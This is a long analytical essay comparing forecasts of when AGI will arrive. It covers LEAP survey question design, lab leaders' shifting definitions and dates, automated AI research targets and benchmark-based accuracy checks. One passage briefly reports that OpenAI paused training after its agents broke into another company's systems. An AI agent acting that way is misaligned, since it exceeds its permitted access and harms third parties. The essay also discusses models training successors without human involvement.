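For the third question, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people. Suppose that 49 of them will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 11 will if it isn't. (titotal's text gives the second number as 13, but the results in the post match 11.) The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is

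0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20 panelists

or 35 percent of the panel. This is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as it does, because squared error rewards people for giving the average outcome. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, which is 11 panelists, or about 20 percent. The same beliefs therefore justify an answer of 35 percent or 20 percent, depending on a scoring rule that few people would have had in mind while filling in a survey.

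Working backwards from the published result shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every expert understood the question, knew the scoring rule and shared the assumptions in titotal's example, so that 86 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 19 percent would otherwise. If p is the experts' average chance of rapid progress,

0.86p + 0.19(1 − p) = 0.23

which gives p ≈ 6 percent. If 10 percent of the panel would choose wrongly in either world, p is 16 percent. Under both sets of assumptions, treating the 23 percent as a probability makes the experts look closer to the lab leaders than they are.

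But many panelists probably didn't answer the question as written. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to misreading it, and titotal suspected that others had too, since the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. Anyone who instead gave their own probability of rapid progress would have given the figure that readers wanted. Nobody knows how many people did this, so the 23 percent can't be converted into a probability.

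#### The institute's defence and correction

Yarrow Bouchard had noticed the problem first. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Bouchard compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0 or 100, so Bouchard concluded that someone who thinks an eruption is 51 percent likely should answer 100, and that no one can infer their probability from that answer.

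That conclusion is right under absolute error but wrong under squared error, where the best answer is 51. So the institute could have treated the answers as probabilities if the panel were sure to be unanimous and correct, and if everyone knew the scoring rule. A question about a volcanic eruption more or less meets the first condition, but one about the general level of AI progress doesn't.

titotal reports three defences from the institute's researchers. They wanted a question they could score, and the panel's votes can be counted even though people may still disagree in 2030 about how much progress there has been. They also had more confidence in the panel than in any one member. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, gave the example of a stubborn panelist called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is useless, but he might still accurately predict what his peers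 will say. Finally, the researchers pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, so a problem with one question has little effect.

The first defence is a good reason to include some questions of this kind. The second is less convincing, because a single answer mixes someone's view of AI with their view of the panel. A 50 percent answer could come from someone who is unsure about progress and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks panelists will choose at random. On the third, titotal accepted that the rest of the report stands but considered this question important because only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general.

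The institute corrected its report by early December 2025. titotal suggested that in future it first ask people directly how likely each scenario is. It could then add questions it can score, such as how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", or how many panelists will agree with the respondent if progress is in fact rapid.

#### A slow scenario that was already fast

Bouchard's original complaint was that the slow scenario was already close to AGI. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and produce songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional human help. Bouchard worried that presenting this as the slowest option would anchor respondents, pulling their estimates towards faster progress.

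In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard pointed out that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. That robot would have to do more than the ones in the slow scenario, which weakens the comparison. A LEAP report author replied to Bouchard that some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved, whereas Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

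The author also explained that panelists who expected even less progress could still choose "slow", since they only had to pick the closest match. The options therefore didn't force sceptics into a wrong answer, but they could still have anchored the panel. People who were unsure how to divide 100 percent among three options may also have given each about a third, which is close to the actual result. As Bouchard said, one version of a question can't show how much its wording biased the answers. To measure that, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a second version with a slower "slow" scenario.

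### Which problems affect the AGI question

The AGI question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities because respondents give the probability of a majority verdict, though that verdict could be wrong.

titotal's arithmetic can't be applied to it directly, because the scenario question depends on a single vote in 2030, while the AGI question is settled the first time that a majority says AGI exists. If the panel wrongly says no in 2045, it can say yes in a later year, so the mistake only causes a delay. If it wrongly says yes, the question is over. Doubts about the panel should therefore affect people's dates more than the 80 percent. Panelists who expect experts to be slow to concede will give a later year, and those who expect a burst of excitement over some new model will give an earlier one.

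A delay seems more likely. Thoughtful people already disagree about whether the slow scenario describes existing systems or nearly impossible ones, and checking performance in every non-physical occupation would be much harder. If the superforecasters allowed five years for the panel to decide, their date for the technology itself would be 2042 instead of 2047. The comparison with LEAP's experts wouldn't change as long as the experts allowed the same amount of time. But a comparison with lab insiders would, because an insider who predicts AGI by 2030 is predicting when the system will exist, not when a few hundred economists and computer scientists will accept it.

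The panel is also unlikely to exist when the question resolves. The institute plans to run LEAP through 2028, so anyone who gives a date of 2047 has to imagine a future panel, much as forecasters in 2022 had to imagine Bostrom giving his verdict in extreme old age. It is also unclear who would vote, since "LEAP panelists" could mean the experts alone or everyone the institute surveys, including about 1,400 members of the public, who would outnumber everyone else. Most people probably ignored these problems and gave a date for AGI. If so, their answers are easier to interpret, but it makes little sense to defend the panel wording as a way to allow scoring, since no one can score a forecast for 2047 for a long time.

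Misreading was probably less common than with the scenarios, because the AGI definition has only two conditions. But the institute's presentation is still confusing. The heading above the results in its 2026 post gives the median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050" and leaves the vote and the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 to the text below. A journalist who copied the heading would repeat the kind of error that the institute corrected in 2025.

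The question mentions 2100, though it has no "slow" scenario to act as an anchor. Someone with no firm view might take that date as a hint to consider the rest of the century, and choose a year near the middle. Both groups' medians are a little before the middle, though that could easily be a coincidence. If 2100 was an anchor, it could have made both groups' dates later and brought them closer together. The institute could test for this by replacing 2100 with 2060 for a random half of the panel.

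The way people express a probability can matter even more than an anchor. In a 2023 survey by the institute, which Bouchard cites, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5 percent. Those who gave it in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, had a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The format and the examples changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

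The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard regarded this as a problem with measuring very low probabilities rather than an effect of the question's wording. That seems right, so the 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 is unlikely to change by a factor of thousands. The risk is greater for forecasts near zero, such as a sceptic's chance of AGI within two years, because a person who has no feel for the difference between 1 percent and 0.001 percent may write 1 percent for both.

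## What lab leaders and AI-focused forecasters put a date on

All LEAP participants were given the same definition of AGI. Lab leaders and AI-focused forecasters choose what to forecast, and their most precise forecasts are for AI that can do the work of an AI company, which is a narrower target than LEAP's. When they forecast general ability, they usually give a range of years without a probability.

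### Forecasts of general ability

Dario Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI". A short summary of his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a system that is smarter than top humans in most domains, acts autonomously over long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and works much faster than people. In the essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

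Amodei wrote that such AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", which means January 2027 to January 2028, but also that it could be "considerably further out". Like his earlier date of 2026, this is the early end of a range, not a median. An article in Fortune (2026) reported that powerful AI may arrive as soon as the next one to two years, but a second Fortune article on the same day said Amodei had written that AI "as capable as all humans" will arrive within two years. The second article turned a possibility into a prediction and replaced his target with a vaguer one.

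OpenAI's charter, as paraphrased by the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, describes AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed" before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. "Probably" suggests a median before 2029, though it isn't clear that he had the charter's definition in mind. By the end of 2025, according to the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz, Altman was calling AGI underdefined and wishing people would agree that it had already "whooshed by". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, published a transcript containing Kantrowitz's account in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026).

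Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in late 2024 that the probability of AI exceeding the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 was "100%". Il Giornale points out that his statements tend to blur AGI and superintelligence. There is also no agreed way to measure humanity's combined intelligence.

#### Hassabis's changing date

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has given the clearest definition of any lab leader. At Davos in January 2026, he said AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, "and I mean all". The system would have to come up with a theory comparable to general relativity, a new genre of art, or a breakthrough mathematical conjecture, and solving an existing conjecture would not be enough. He also required physical intelligence and gave elite athletes as the example. He thought AGI in this sense was five to ten years away, or 2031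 to 2036.

A few months later, at Stanford, Hassabis said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". In October 2026 he shortened the forecast again, to 2028 or perhaps 2029, in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). The latest year in his range had moved from 2036 to 2029 in nine months.

Hassabis may have changed his mind about the technology, but his definition may also have become easier to meet. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives the October definition as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. "A broad range" is less than "all", and Kanchwala's version doesn't mention physical skill. But Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI in October, so he probably still requires original science. Marcus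 agrees with the January definition and expects no AGI this decade.

#### Definitions based on money

Commercial definitions of AGI avoid judgments about intelligence. The best-known is the $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on. Profit can be verified, but it depends on prices, competition and the cost of data centres as well as on what the AI can do. The AI Futures Project suggested in the comments on its April 2026 forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that advertising alone could bring OpenAI $100 billion in annualised revenue. Revenue isn't profit, but a company could evidently get a long way towards the threshold with a chatbot that can't replace any workers. And if several companies sold AI that could do every office job, competition might keep all of their profits below the threshold.

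In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement that requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. This is closer to LEAP's method because a group of people decides, but LEAP's panelists have written criteria to apply, and the companies' announcement did not define AGI.

#### "AGI 2027"

One prominent forecast doesn't define AGI. The State of AI Report is an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, who makes predictions for the following year and then grades them. The last of the nine predictions in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

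The other eight describe events, such as a card company introducing a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. The wording of the report's past predictions affected their grades. One prediction for 2026 was that a major retailer would report more than 5 percent of its online sales from AI agents' purchases and that advertising spending on such agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did buy things, but neither figure was established, so the prediction counted as a miss. Another was that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery. Several groups reported discoveries, but people disagreed about their significance, so the prediction counted as partly right. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

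In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) argues that no one will be able to grade the prediction "AGI 2027", because at the end of 2027 some people will say that AGI is here and others that it is far off, and neither side can prove the other wrong. Lee also considers the defence that leaving out a definition could be more honest than picking one, because any definition of AGI largely determines the date. This defence is unconvincing, because a forecaster who states a definition gives readers a claim they can check, even if those readers would have chosen another definition.

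Another of Benaich's predictions on the same subject is more informative because it specifies a task and a human opponent. He expects an autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda to beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. Someone would still have to decide what counts as winning.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

OpenAI has a separate goal for AI research, with a much more exact date than any in its statements about AGI. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal, and it set March 2028 as the target for the second.

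The company uses "intern" to mean a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Fortune (2026) adds that this system could set its own research questions. March 2028 is a company goal with no stated probability. A company might set such a date because it thinks success is likely, or because an ambitious deadline motivates staff and investors.

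OpenAI's own figures suggest that its agents are still far from doing a researcher's job. In August 2026 its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. But people still did the work that distinguishes a researcher from an intern, setting the priorities and deciding which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced.

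#### Clark's odds

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives about a 60 percent chance of automated AI research and development by the end of 2028, and a 30 percent chance by the end of 2027 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). By this he means that a frontier model is able to train its own successor with no human involved. Linear interpolation between the two figures puts his median around the end of August 2028, making him one of the few insiders with a usable median.

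His target requires the ability to build a successor, and he qualifies even that with "could plausibly". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a model "fully training its successor", which sounds like something the model actually does. The difference could matter because training a frontier model is expensive, and a company may not want to hand the whole job to an AI even if it could. OpenAI, for example, writes that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome it should pursue.

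Clark also gives 30 percent to 2028 alone, but thinks that if what he is forecasting doesn't happen by the end of that year, the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency. Someone with that view has a median in 2028 but could still think there is a substantial chance of a long wait.

#### The automated coder and what follows it

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones in sequence. The first is the automated coder, which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

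The definition compares AI working alone with people working alone. A company could therefore reach the milestone while its engineers were still very useful, as long as losing them would hurt the company less than losing the AI. No company will ever have to choose between the two, and one reader asked how anyone would know when a company had reached the milestone.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same definition and the same model, so none of the two-year gap between their forecasts comes from wording. Lifland attributed much of it to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that extrapolating from today's coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland's intuition is that it will take longer, according to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

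By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added a simpler way to estimate the date, based on how much AI speeds up programming. If the speedup is u, the method assumes that u − 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were a speedup of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 when the automated coder arrives. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, and the time required is

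5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

which gives about May 2028. The weakest input is the present speedup. Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4 in April, and the group suspects them of overestimating it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from there, with the same doubling time, the calculation gives the spring of 2030.

The group's August forecasts were slightly shorter than its April ones. The group also clarified that it now assumes AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Until then, its forecasters hadn't agreed on whether to allow for a slowdown.

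That assumption makes the dates earlier than those in an ordinary forecast, and companies have already departed from it. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems. But the effect on overall research may have been modest. When new restrictions in August cut the computing power going to OpenAI's most advanced class of models by 59 percent in a week, other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

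The next milestone is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the AI Futures Project means by AGI. A reader of the April update took a date of about July 2029 from its charts and asked whether the group really saw a 50 percent chance that AI could by then design a complex machine as well as an expert mechanical engineer. The reply was yes, although the definition excludes building the machine. The date must have come from Kokotajlo's chart, since Lifland's median for the automated coder alone was later. The final milestone is superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

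### Comparing the targets with LEAP's definition

The table compares these targets with LEAP's definition of AGI. None of the others includes a cost limit or requires the system to be for sale, and most have no judge to decide whether they have been met.

| Target | Date | Work covered | Human standard | Physical work | Cost and availability | Judge | Compared with LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
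| LEAP's AGI | 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts), if before 2100 | Every non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional, on 90% of tasks | No | At most five times human labour; on sale | Most of the panel | |
| Amodei's powerful AI | 2027 at the earliest | Most domains | Better than top humans | Not listed | None | None | Higher standard, less breadth |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | None in the charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Unclear | None | None | Probably easier |
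| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | March 2028 (goal) | AI research | Not stated | No | None | OpenAI, if it follows the intern | Easier |
| Clark's successor-building AI | 60% by end of 2028 | AI research and development | Able to do without humans | No | None | None | Mostly easier |
| Hassabis's AGI, January 2026 | 2031 to 2036 | All cognitive abilities | The greatest scientists and artists | Yes | None | None | Harder |
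| Hassabis's AGI, October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | A broad range of abilities | Human level | Not mentioned | None | None | Not comparable |
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 (April 2026) | Software engineering at an AI company | The company's engineers | No | None | None | Mostly easier |
| TED-AI | About July 2029 (April 2026) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | No | None | None | Harder on ability |
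| State of AI Report's AGI | 2027 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not comparable |

The targets that concern only coding or AI research are mostly easier than LEAP's, but they are stricter in one respect. Under LEAP's definition, a system can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. If that tenth included choosing which experiments to run, the system could qualify as AGI and still be unable to build a successor without human help. It could also outperform the 90th-percentile programmer but fall short of the engineers at a leading AI company. These differences are unlikely to explain why LEAP's date is so much later, since its definition also covers law, accounting, management and all other office work.

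TED-AI, meaning AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would meet LEAP's performance standard or come very close, because LEAP requires less skill. It might fall short only because "virtually" could leave out a few occupations. Kokotajlo's date of 2029 is therefore earlier than the superforecasters' 2047 even though his target is mostly harder.

### From automated coding to every occupation

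An automated coder in mid-2028 is compatible with LEAP's AGI in 2047, because the first concerns one occupation and the second requires AI to learn every non-physical occupation. A superforecaster could accept Kokotajlo's date for the coder and still expect AGI in 2047 if they think AI will need 19 more years to learn the rest.

Kokotajlo's April medians imply a much shorter interval, with TED-AI only about a year after the automated coder. Even if LEAP's cost limit, commercial availability requirement and vote added a year or two, his date for LEAP's AGI would be in the early 2030s. Leaving those conditions aside, the two sides would agree on about one year of the interval between automating coding and automating everything else, and disagree about the other 18. Most of the apparent difference between definitions is therefore a disagreement about how fast AI would get from one to the other.

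LEAP's AGI question doesn't show when its superforecasters expect an automated coder, so that split is only one possibility. If they expect it in 2038, about 10 of the 19 years would come from disagreement about coding, 8 from disagreement about how long the rest will take, and 1 from the definitions. In both cases, differences that both sides would recognise as wording explain very little of the gap. Asking the superforecasters when LEAP's AGI will arrive if an automated coder exists by the end of 2028 would show which case is closer to the truth.

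#### The case for a short interval

Insiders argue that AI research is a special occupation because automating it speeds up the automation of the others. Once AI can write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, a company can do far more research with the same staff. That research produces a better model, which does the next round of research better. Amodei writes, in an essay passage excerpted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, that this loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic repeated the idea in June 2026 without a date, writing that AI systems could become capable of designing and training their successors "in the near future".

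Clark argues that the loop doesn't require genius, because most progress in AI comes from making a working system larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and little of this takes original insight. He cites an Anthropic test in which models speed up the code for training a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. On a harder test, in which AI systems had to turn raw models into useful assistants, the best scored 25 to 28 percent, against 51 percent for human researchers. Clark conceded in May that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, and said this was why he didn't expect full automation in 2027.

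The AI Futures Project builds a short interval between the automated coder and TED-AI into its forecasts. Brendan Halstead gives the automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035, which makes him less confident than the group's model. In each simulation, he caps the time from the automated coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. At least three quarters of his simulations therefore reach TED-AI within ten years of the automated coder, whatever else the model predicts. He added the caps because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. That concern is reasonable, but the caps are a judgment, and they rule out most of the long intervals a superforecaster would need to arrive at a forecast of 2047.

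The interval also depends on how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. Hardly anyone has measured this rate. Kokotajlo estimates it at 3 on the model's scale and Lifland at 2.3, and Lifland considers this difference the biggest reason they disagree about what happens after the automated coder.

#### The case for a long interval

Sceptics can begin with AI research itself. OpenAI expects that as AI takes over some tasks, the ones it can't do will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that computing power may become a tighter limit too. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the effect. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

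1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding and similar work make up 80 percent of AI research, the twentyfold coding speedup that Kokotajlo gives for the time of the automated coder would make the research as a whole only about 4.2 times faster (1 / (0.2 + 0.8/20)).

This is much less than 20, but it would still cut 19 years of progress at today's pace to about four and a half. For the interval to last 19 years despite such a speedup, the remaining work would have to take nearly 80 years at today's pace. A superforecaster who accepts an automated coder in 2028 and still expects AGI in 2047 therefore has to believe either that research will speed up far less than this, which would take severe bottlenecks, or that the other occupations are extremely far from automation.

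The second reply is that skill at coding may not carry over to other work. Running a program shows whether it works, which gives an AI quick, easy feedback to learn from. Clark acknowledges that some of his evidence comes from tasks with this advantage. It may take years to find out whether a manager's decision or a lawyer's advice was right, and few companies record such work in a form an AI could learn from. Lifland expects a shortage of data to lengthen timelines a little where artificial data can't replace real data. One of LEAP's experts, quoted by Gizmodo, made the broader point with an old saying: "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it."

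Reliability is a related problem. Marcus argued in his predictions for 2026 that language models still aren't reliable and that agents had failed to become so in 2025. OpenAI's later data partly supports him. Success rates on its researchers' tasks rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That is tolerable when an engineer is supervising, but a system that has to outperform a professional without an expert's help must be more reliable, and the last few errors may be the hardest to remove.

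The third reply, slow adoption, is the most popular but the least relevant to LEAP's definition. The LEAP expert who quoted the old saying also wrote, when explaining an answer to the 2025 scenario question, that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". Another expected thousands or even millions of bottlenecks to appear as other processes sped up. Clark agrees that AI will run into slow parts of the economy, such as drug trials. But LEAP's definition only requires AGI to be on sale and able to do the work. If a hospital takes ten years to buy it, that delays the economic effect but not AGI itself, except insofar as panelists won't believe in the ability until they see it in use.

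## Forecasts on questions that leave little room for interpretation

A forecaster who expects AGI in 2047 may disagree with a lab leader about the pace of AI, or may only have a harder milestone in mind. One way to tell is to compare forecasters' and lab leaders' predictions about outcomes that are easier to check than AGI, such as a test score or a gold medal.

If superforecasters and AI insiders give different forecasts on a question that leaves little room for interpretation, the disagreement is probably real. Similar forecasts are much weaker evidence that the two groups agree about what AI will be able to do, because two people can expect the same score on a coding test in 2027 and have completely different ideas about whether a system with that score could run an office.

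Lab insiders have rarely answered precise questions alongside superforecasters. Most of the available comparisons are between superforecasters and either published experts or AI-focused forecasters.

### Test scores and a gold medal

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast scores on three AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (an exam covering 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, published in September 2025.

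| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but on every question the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that superforecasters expected the Olympiad medal in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. Different definitions of AGI can't explain that five-year gap. Superforecasters also gave the later date for "advanced AI" in the same tournament, so at least in 2022 they really did expect slower progress.

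One burst of progress in language models produced all four results, so they are less independent than they look. The experts' advantage also didn't extend to the rest of the tournament. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts predicted 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

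The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI. The climate specialists were presumably different people from the AI specialists, so experts in general may tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on. Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

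The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. An accurate forecast about MMLU is therefore little reason to trust the same person's forecast for 2050.

#### A benchmark with fifteen problems

LEAP's experts made a similar mistake three years later. In November and December 2025, they forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

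A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the benchmark was a crude measure of progress, even though the question was precise. The median expert's forecast for 2026 amounted to about two correct answers.

Todd gives an even higher score of 53 percent by the end of 2025. That would be eight problems out of 15, though perhaps not the same 15. Either score came years earlier than the experts predicted. The superforecasters disagreed a lot among themselves, and a quarter of them predicted at least 60 percent by 2030. On the questions in that wave of LEAP where the two groups differed, experts usually expected more progress than superforecasters.

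### The eight-hour task

By spring 2026 the order had reversed on at least one precise question. In April and May, LEAP's panelists forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks, measured in human working time, at 80 percent success. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians:

| | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches eight hours |
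|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Superforecasters and experts nearly agreed about 2026 but were two years apart on the eight-hour mark. The experts expected the horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, which means doubling roughly every seven months. Getting from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another

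log₂(8 / 3.4) ≈ 1.2 doublings

If those doublings take from the end of 2026 until at least the start of 2030, each lasts about two and a half years. The experts' two answers therefore imply a sharp slowdown after 2026, while the superforecasters' imply a milder one, with each doubling taking 10 to 20 months.

Some experts may have chosen a late date for reasons unrelated to AI's ability, such as a suspicion that METR will stop updating the benchmark. Others may have been careless about the arithmetic. But neither explanation involves a loose definition, and both groups faced the same wording, so the experts' later dates are reasonable evidence that superforecasters had become the more optimistic group about AI's progress in software.

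Both groups may have been too cautious. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already close to both groups' forecasts for the end of December.

#### What agreement about the benchmark leaves open

The superforecasters' median date for eight-hour tasks is 19 years before their date for AGI as LEAP defines it, and the experts' is 20 years before theirs. Both AGI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Both groups therefore expect about two decades to pass between a coding agent that can reliably do a day's work and a system that outperforms professionals in every office job.

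Someone at an AI company who forecast 2028 for the eight-hour task would give about the same answer as a typical superforecaster on the benchmark question, even if they expected AGI in 2029.

There is good reason to doubt that the benchmark predicts much about other work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier. He compared METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If Naam is right, a forecaster can expect the benchmark to reach eight hours soon and AGI to arrive much later without contradiction.

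People can dispute what even a precise result means. An earlier LEAP question was about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with ones that superforecasters made in 2024. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in 2026 that an AI system outranked superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, and that seventeen did on questions the institute generates from datasets.

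Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim of parity. The company hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters still beat the models "by a large margin" in that site's quarterly contests, where the human forecasts are always new. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. But the objection about old forecasts is fair, and it is unrelated to how clearly the institute worded its question.

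### Scoring company leaders beside forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of predictions, including those of AI company leaders, with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. In Todd's view, someone who expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

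Many of the forecasts Todd scored came from LEAP, which he had joined in August 2025, and he scored his own answers along with everyone else's. The table shows some of the results he reports.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
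| METR's horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (published AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, which mathematicians have not yet validated |

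Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The sceptics' worst errors were about what AI can do, which matters for capability definitions of AGI. They have so far been right about the broad economic effects that some deployment definitions require.

The misses in the table probably have a common cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many of his own forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. The fast trend continued, so nearly every forecast of this kind was too low. The 18 months are therefore closer to a single test than to a dozen separate ones. Todd's ranking also has an exception, because superforecasters predicted no slower growth in METR's horizon than experts did.

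#### Whether the comparison is fair

Anyone can calculate the error in a forecast of 32 percent on FrontierMath. To grade a chief executive's remark, a scorer first has to decide what it claimed and what would count as fulfilling it. For example, Amodei said that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and hardly anything that happens in 2026 could refute that.

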